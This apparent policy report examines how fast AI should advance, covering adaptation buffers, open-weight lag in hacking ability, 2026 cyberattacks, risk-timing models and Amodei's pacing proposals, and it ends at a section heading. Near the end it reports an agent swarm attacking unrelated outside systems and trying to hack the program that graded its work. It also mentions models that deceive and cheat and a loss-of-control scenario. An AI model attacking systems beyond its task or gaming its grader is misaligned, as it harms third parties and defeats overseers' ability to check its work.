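Some early work is useful because it lets people get help from AI sooner. For example, a government could change purchasing and privacy rules that would otherwise stop its officials from using advanced AI in a crisis.

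With this test, planners don't have to forecast exact dates, but they still have to forecast the order in which capabilities will arrive, which can also be hard. For example, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem before any model could meet Epoch AI's standard for its employees' ordinary work. A hospital that leaves its security to future AI assumes that AI will get good at repairing software before criminals can use it to break in, and that the hospital can install the repairs quickly.

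### Adapting to capabilities that spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) considers what people can do once a dangerous capability is widely available. Most plans for managing advanced AI rely on controlling what models can do or who can use them, which becomes harder as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million worth of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Controls also block useful work, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses with terrorists may also refuse to help medical students.

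Adaptation means reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability or its spread. Bernardi and colleagues divide it into three kinds of measure, which a country could use against attacks on its hospitals:

- **Avoidance** makes people less likely to attempt an attack. For example, police forces can agree to help one another catch attackers abroad.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by using AI to find and repair weak software.
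- **Remedy** limits the damage when an attack succeeds. A hospital can keep backup power and rehearse restoring its systems.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting, which means repeatedly identifying a threat, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. They note that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Rapid AI progress leaves less time for each cycle. If a cycle takes a year and attackers get better tools every six months, those tools will have improved twice by the time defenders finish each response.

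The time available to prepare depends partly on how long only a few actors have the most capable models. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this buffer, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner argues that governments cannot extend the buffer indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing a given capability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

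She does support short delays before developers openly release dangerous capabilities. Better forecasting also helps, because defenders can start work once they are confident that a capability is coming. But she does not expect the strategy to be enough if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also doubts that it would work against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than they are.

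### How long the buffer lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough measure of the buffer. Analysts take the most capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, and check how long ago the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers, were equally good. The UK's AI Security Institute did this for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Epoch AI lists its several published estimates in *Open-weight models*. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka made another in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using scores collected by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

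| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | About 3 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 separate hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulations than tasks and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The simulated network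 also had no defenders.

The lag in hacking is sometimes shorter than the overall lag. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so by these tests it was six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

A hacking buffer of about six and a half months is short compared with the time many defences take to build. If a hospital starts work on a defence when a capability first appears and needs a year to finish, it will be vulnerable for five and a half months after the capability becomes available to download. To finish in time, it would have to start five and a half months before the capability appeared anywhere, so it would still need a forecast.

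Faster progress could shorten the buffer further. The four-month overall lag that Epoch AI measured corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. If closed and open-weight models both improved twice as fast, the gap would stay at 8 points but the lag would fall to about two months. If only the closed models sped up, the gap would widen and the lag would eventually grow.

The lag also leaves out attackers who get access to closed models by fraud or theft. It can be too pessimistic about criminals who cannot afford to run a capable model. But cost was not much of an obstacle in AISI's tests. One run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight.

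### Cybersecurity in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interpreted the warning as an admission that governments could no longer keep these abilities from malicious users.

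If AISI's lag of four to seven months held from April, open-weight models of similar ability would arrive between August and November, although AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight developers could match the latest jump. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Some attackers used cheap open-weight models, but others bought illegally resold access to AI models. Attackers with access to the best closed models did not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, so the timing alone cannot show that the catch-up caused the rise.

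AI was also finding flaws in software faster than people were fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. To clear the rest within six and a half months, maintainers would have to fix about 750 a month, more than three times the 217 fixes recorded in total by then.

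The ledger probably overstates the problem somewhat. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating it, and they had had little time to address the newest reports. Large companies can also work much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

In November 2026, Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported more than 100,000 recorded flaws so far that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but that share was roughly the same as before, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

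Publishing a repair can help attackers because it reveals what was wrong. In October, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could use published repairs for Firefox to build working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Counting a flaw as fixed when the maintainer publishes a repair therefore overstates how well protected users are.

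The National Cyber Security Centre's account is more reassuring. The attacks the centre had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This suggests that most victims needed to adopt existing defences rather than wait for new ones. However, the centre can describe only the attacks it knows about, and the most skilful attackers are probably the hardest to detect.

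People disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Yoshua Bengio thinks AI's ability to help hackers has grown far faster than people's ability to detect and block such use (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*). Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help defenders more in the end (*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, 2026). He argues that companies neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive, and that AI makes it cheap. Small hospitals that cannot afford security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch their networks around the clock. He accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner. The backlog of repairs and the autumn's attacks are consistent with both views, because Barak's prediction is about the period after defenders have had time to catch up.

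### Whether more time leads to more preparation

Barak doubts an assumption behind many arguments for slowing AI, that people would use the extra time to prepare. Governments reacted quickly to Covid but slowly to climate change, which they had known about for decades. He concludes that a pause in AI development would not automatically give society useful time to adapt, especially if the risks from AI, like those from climate change, are spread out, politically disputed, and gradual at first and then sudden. He is more convinced by the argument that a pause would let safety research catch up.

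The earlier formula for the exposed period illustrates his point. Delaying a capability by six months shortens that period by up to six months if work on the defence starts when it would have without the delay. If people respond to the delay by starting that work six months later, the period is as long as before.

Two cases cannot establish how people will respond to AI, and Covid and climate change differ in much more than the time available. Covid killed people within weeks and the danger was obvious, while climate change does its damage slowly and cutting emissions affects almost every industry. The comparison shows that time alone is not enough to make people prepare, though it may still help those who are already preparing.

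Governments also responded quickly to Covid, but only once it was spreading. Yudkowsky had cited the pandemic as an example of governments failing to act on a visible warning. Both descriptions can be right, because a government can neglect to prepare for a disaster and then react quickly when it happens. For an AI capability that does most of its damage in the first few weeks, a quick reaction would come too late.

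The events of 2026 partly fit Barak's argument and partly count against it. Organisations that suffered preventable attacks had often had years to adopt basic protections, so a few more months might have made little difference to them. The maintainers in Anthropic's ledger, by contrast, had a list of specific flaws to repair, and extra time before attackers found the same flaws would have been useful. A delay is therefore likely to help most where people have already agreed on the work, assigned it and paid for it.

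### Measuring preparedness in one domain

Preparedness is easier to measure in cybersecurity than in most other areas, because much of the work leaves records. A hospital network could track several things:

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported flaws with a repair | Whether maintainers are keeping up | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Time from a repair's publication to its installation | How long attackers can exploit a known flaw | Staff who give their passwords to criminals |
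| Share of accounts that need more than a password | Protection against stolen passwords | Attacks that bypass the login page |
| Time to restore systems from offline copies in a drill | How long an attack would disrupt care | Theft of patients' records |

An average of these measures would not be meaningful, because attackers look for the weakest point. Suppose a hospital has 20 computers connected to the internet, and each has a 95 percent chance of having every important security update. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one computer is missing an update is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Raising the figure for each computer to 99 percent would cut this to 18 percent. That improvement of four percentage points could therefore matter more than a much larger improvement in another measure.

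The measures also affect one another. Good offline copies make a missed repair less damaging, but they don't help a patient whose records criminals have already published. Adding up scores for different sectors similarly ignores how the sectors depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues describe how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still late because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital with excellent computer security may also have to close if its water company has no computer security.

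Spending is easy to add up, but it measures effort rather than results. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for projects to protect society from AI-related harm, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience to AI, with no separate figure for resilience. Even an exact total would be hard to interpret, because Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well resilience measures work against dangers from AI.

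A hospital can still compare the buffer with the time each of its own measures takes. If it needs nine months to install a new defence across its network and the buffer is six and a half months, it has to start two and a half months before the capability appears or install the defence faster.

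## The dispute over what pace is acceptable

Better forecasts would not settle every dispute about whether to slow AI, because the decision also depends on what a government most wants to protect. Suppose three ministers agree that AI able to cure most diseases could arrive next year, that it would have a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and that waiting another year would reduce that chance to 4 percent. One wants to go ahead because of the patients who would die during the delay. Another wants to wait because extinction would also mean that no future generations are born. The third accepts that waiting would save lives on balance, but opposes it because the government would have to monitor private data centres.

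### A break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent, die each year. If AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean the deaths of that share of people now alive. If only the lives of people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. The ministers' delay narrowly meets this condition.

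In general, the cut that a year's delay has to achieve is roughly:

yearly death rate × share of deaths AI would prevent ÷ chance that the delay helps

| Assumptions | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| AI prevents every death, and the delay is certain to help | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
| The delay has a one-in-four chance of helping | 3 points, if it helps |
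| AI prevents a third of deaths, and the delay has a one-in-four chance of helping | 1 point, if it helps |
| Each prevented death adds 10 years of life, and extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.19 points |
| Future generations count equally for the next billion years | 0.0000001 points |

Counting years of life instead of lives favours delay, because most people who die are old. But if AI could also stop ageing, an 80-year-old who died waiting would lose as many future years as a child would, and the required cut would return to 0.75 points. The required cut is also smaller when the risk from AI is high, about 0.6 points at a 20 percent risk, because AI might have killed some of the people who die during the wait.

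The calculation leaves out pain and poverty, which AI might relieve sooner without a delay. It also leaves out disasters that kill many people but not everyone, which a delay might prevent.

### Future generations

The last row of the table follows an argument in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), published a year after he proposed differential technological development. He imagined people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If it has ten trillion stars and each can support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each person lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

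Bostrom nonetheless concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

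A permanent pause could itself be such a loss. If a one-year pause had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming permanent, it would have to reduce other existential risks by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is a million times the figure in the table. So even someone who cares mainly about the distant future has reason to examine how a pause would end.

The argument also depends on adding up the value of all possible lives, whenever they occur. Bostrom contrasted this with a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad for the people it kills but the absence of later generations harms nobody. Someone with that view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before technology can prevent it.

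### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom worked out the second view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it reduces everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people an average of 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, a launch raises life expectancy whenever:

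(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33 percent. Bostrom compares the launch to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore added safety research that reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and calculated how long to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

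| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If safety progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is negligible, waiting usually achieves too little.

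The waits are short partly because Bostrom makes the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate. To give people an average of 40 more years, he has to assume that 2.5 percent of them die each year. The real figure is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are decades away from the ages at which people usually die. The assumption greatly shortens the wait when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points, which is almost exactly the break-even point if 2.5 percent of people die each year, so the model gives a wait of only eight months. With a death rate of 1 percent, which leaves some room for today's population to grow older, the same formula gives more than eight years.

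Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. His more elaborate models assume that safety researchers will learn fastest in the first weeks and months after they have a system capable of AGI to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. OpenAI made a similar case in 2023 for an early start and a slow takeoff. Bostrom would also rather have a policy that responds to safety tests than a fixed launch date.

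People alive today would not all choose the same launch date. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving them priority would favour an earlier launch. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, people might pause too early and refuse to pause again when it would help more, or an exemption for national security might move AI development into the military. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

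Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gave less extreme results. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Bostrom's critics mostly attacked his starting point. When he posted the paper online, one reader objected that people alive now care about what happens to humanity after their deaths. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste than on the comfort of current citizens. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more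 to gain from fast AI progress than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Bostrom remarks that the chance of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die, which raises another difficulty. On that reading, killing 97 percent of humanity for certain would count as an improvement under the simple model if the other 3 percent could then live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept that, which suggests that most people want more from a policy than a higher average.

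### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones used models to ask how much danger would be worth accepting in return for higher incomes and longer lives. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the article in 2024.

In the simplest model, using AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The value of life rises as people get richer, so at some point further growth is no longer worth the danger. In this model, people should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, a threshold found by dividing the growth rate by the risk.

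How long people should use AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and people should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich if they survive. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction to raise their incomes by 57 percent.

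The result is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, growth divided by risk is only five, which is below the current value of life. People should then not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can measure the real risk well enough to tell 1 percent from 2.

His second model has a single risk at the moment people adopt AI, and calculates the highest risk worth taking:

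| What AI delivers if it goes well | γ about 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth hardly changes the answer, because money can improve a life only up to a limit. The prospect of longer lives changes it greatly, because people who value additional years are then weighing one chance of survival against another.

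Jones also tested what happens when people care more about the future. If AI makes them richer but doesn't extend their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as in Bostrom's argument of 2003. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because all future generations would live longer too. This second result assumes that people must adopt AI now or never. If they could wait and get the same longer lives more safely, nearly all of those generations would still benefit, and caring about them would again be a reason to delay. Jones notes that waiting for a lower risk may be the best choice. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to cover pauses. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden found that some pause was optimal in certain cases.

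In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones also says that the entrepreneurs who design AI, and so set its pace, may tolerate more risk than the average person. He expects people in poor countries to tolerate more risk than people in rich ones, because extra income is worth more to them.

### Positions on pace

Accelerationists think AI should advance as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and compared those deaths to murder. In the break-even calculation, they count as the harm from delay. He sees almost no benefit from delay to weigh against them, because he regards the idea that AI will decide to kill people as a confusion.

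Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed defensive acceleration, which favours technologies such as vaccines, air filters and secure software that protect people without giving anyone central control. It is a version of differential technological development with a strong concern for liberty. In 2025 he added that governments should prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

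Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that businesses and public bodies take decades to reorganise around a major technology, however fast its capabilities grow. They want governments to build resilience and avoid drastic restrictions, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

*AI 2027* warns that developers could lose control of AI once it automates AI research. Its scenario has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading American company slows down and people survive, but a small committee ends up with enormous power. *AI 2027* does not present the second ending as a recommendation.

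In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but this statement set no end date. The ban would still allow less powerful AI. If such systems could find most of the cures expected from superintelligence, a ban would lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom's models imply.

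| Position | Main factual belief | Main value |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationism | Delay costs many lives, and AI is very unlikely to kill everyone | Freedom to build and rapid relief of hardship |
| Defensive acceleration | Defences can keep up if people develop them deliberately | Safety without central control |
| AI as normal technology | Slow adoption will leave time to adapt | Dispersed power, with the burden of proof on those who restrict |
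| *AI 2027* authors | AI may soon improve faster than people can control it | Keeping human control, even if benefits come later |
| Superintelligence statement | Nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely | Public consent before an irreversible step |

Some of these disputes would largely disappear if people agreed on the facts. If Andreessen came to believe that AI had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a year's delay would cut this to 15 percent, his concern for lives would give him a reason to wait. Agreement on the facts might not settle the dispute over the superintelligence statement's demand for public support, because someone could be sure that superintelligence was safe and still think that a few companies had no right to build it without asking the public.

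Barak describes a conflict between control and distribution that runs through several of these positions. Fear of terrorists or rogue AI leads people to restrict access to the best models and to research, while fear of tyranny leads them to spread AI widely and demand openness from companies and governments. Either policy can worsen the danger the other addresses. Barak worries especially about a few people gaining too much power, so he wants restrictions to be narrow and aimed at specific, measurable risks.

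The same conflict affects any proposal to pause. A pause might cover the training of new models, all AI research, or the sale of existing models. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling old ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the position of states that already had nuclear weapons. But slowing down does not always require central control. Barak was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a later proposal from the group behind *AI 2027*, included complete openness about research and wide access to AI.

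### Whether the disagreement is really about values

Unlike the ministers, real opponents seldom agree on every forecast. In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied how people who disagree about AI risk justify their opinions. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into separate premises, including some that the speakers left unstated. Two people checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

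The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which they conflicted. They concentrated on "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled their other differences. For existential risk, the average shares were:

- **Causes:** 40.1 percent concerned how one thing leads to another, such as whether many good AI systems could contain a bad one.
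- **Forecasts:** 25.7 percent concerned what will happen.
- **Current facts:** 19.0 percent concerned what is already true.
- **Values:** 11.1 percent concerned what is desirable.

Most of the rest were about definitions. Values accounted for even less of the disagreement about jobs, at 6.7 percent, but for about a third of the disagreement about AI companionship, where people argued over what counts as a good relationship.

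One of the pairs was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but their most basic disagreement is about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

This suggests that although people now argue more openly about how fast AI should improve, much of that argument still depends on what they expect AI to do, and not only on their values. METR's pilot survey is further evidence, since its experts and superforecasters disagreed by a factor of dozens about the effects of faster progress.

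However, the podcast guests were mostly discussing how dangerous AI is, which is largely a factual question. A study of arguments about whether to slow down might find more disagreement over values. Koçak and colleagues also counted disagreements without measuring how much each one affects a decision. Two people who both call extinction unacceptable may never discover that only one of them would accept a 2 percent risk of it to cure cancer. In Jones's model, changing γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 35 percent to about 5 percent, with no change in any forecast.

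### What the public wants

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that 64 percent of US adults surveyed said AI was developing too fast. Another 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it too slow, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

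Other polls had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63 percent in February, with 2 percent saying "too slowly" and 16 percent unsure. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71 percent), independents (59 percent) and Republicans (66 percent) thought AI was advancing too quickly. In March, a slight majority told Quinnipiac University that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

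Polls give mixed evidence on whether older people are more impatient, as Bostrom's argument implies they should be. In a Fox News poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to favour rapid development. But YouGov found that people over 45 were less likely than younger adults to be content with the current pace.

These answers show a widespread preference for caution, but not how much people would give up for it. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of their job, and might still object to a year's delay in a cancer treatment. The Fox News poll came closer to offering a real choice because its question included a possible downside of caution. Eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

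The same voters disagreed about who should oversee AI. About 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. A politician who promised to slow AI could therefore claim broad support for doing so, but not for putting any particular body in charge of it.

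## 2026: proposals to slow the pace of development

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed slowing AI down and called a substantial slowdown untenable. In his essay that month, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wanted companies and governments to "intervene as surgically as possible" and acknowledged that AI might advance much more slowly than he imagined. By the end of November, he was asking Congress to limit the speed of AI development.

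### From blocking releases to slowing research

In June, Amodei called for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He used the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic had previously supported little more than transparency laws. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the worst of them. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that the dangers had become clear enough to regulate.

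He wanted the US to regulate the most capable models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check every model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. However, a power to block releases does little to stop a developer from using an unreleased model internally to build the next one.

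The same month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dealt with that internal research. Quartz (2026) reported that co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, they gave few details but pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine, and said that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

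Amodei himself called for a slowdown on 12 September, the date of Chen (2026), *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. One was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR's later estimate for Anthropic broadly supports this, but Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own.

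Amodei's other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way, but weaker evidence for his timetable, which depends on how fast their abilities grow.

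Amodei thought the 2023 call for a six-month pause had made little sense, because safety researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to work on safety. OpenAI's 2023 case for an early start and a slow takeoff relied on the same idea, that time is more useful once there are advanced systems to study.

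His plan had three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who had committed to it in September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. | Anthropic, which asked governments to require the same of its rivals |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. | Nobody. Amodei said parts of it were legally difficult and needed government support |
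| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them. | Nobody |

Anthropic had therefore promised to let outsiders watch its work, but had not promised to slow down. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

### Agreement and objections

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed within hours to Amodei's proposal that their companies slow down together (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, but that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented and Washington called the whole thing a hoax. The agreement committed the companies to very little, because no arrangement for a joint slowdown existed.

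Trent suspected that a slowdown would work as a moat, protecting the companies already in front. A rule that slows every developer equally does preserve the leader's advantage, and Anthropic was arguably the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought that Amodei was sincere but that his commercial ambitions came first, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. (Altman said later that month that OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".)

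Karpf thought the ideas might be good, but his main objection was that companies should not be the ones to design the system that regulates them, however good their leaders' intentions. He cited an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

He also doubted that embedded evaluators would work without the force of law. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also argued that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, but that they are no longer independent if the company's funders pay them equally well. Karpf compared the arrangement to the one between the energy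 company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron's collapse.

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn supports only part of this criticism. METR accepted no payment and said publicly that Anthropic should have described its acceleration more informatively, which suggests that METR stayed independent. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR could not overrule it. METR's lack of authority was therefore a more obvious weakness than any lack of independence.

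Some critics feared that China would overtake the US during a slowdown. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* instead criticised Amodei's June essay for excluding too much of the world. The essay had proposed a coalition of democracies that other countries could join later. The Toda paper argued that countries with no part in writing the rules would be unlikely to cooperate, and that AI's risks would extend beyond the coalition's borders. The September plan partly answers this objection by including authoritarian governments.

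### The White House accord

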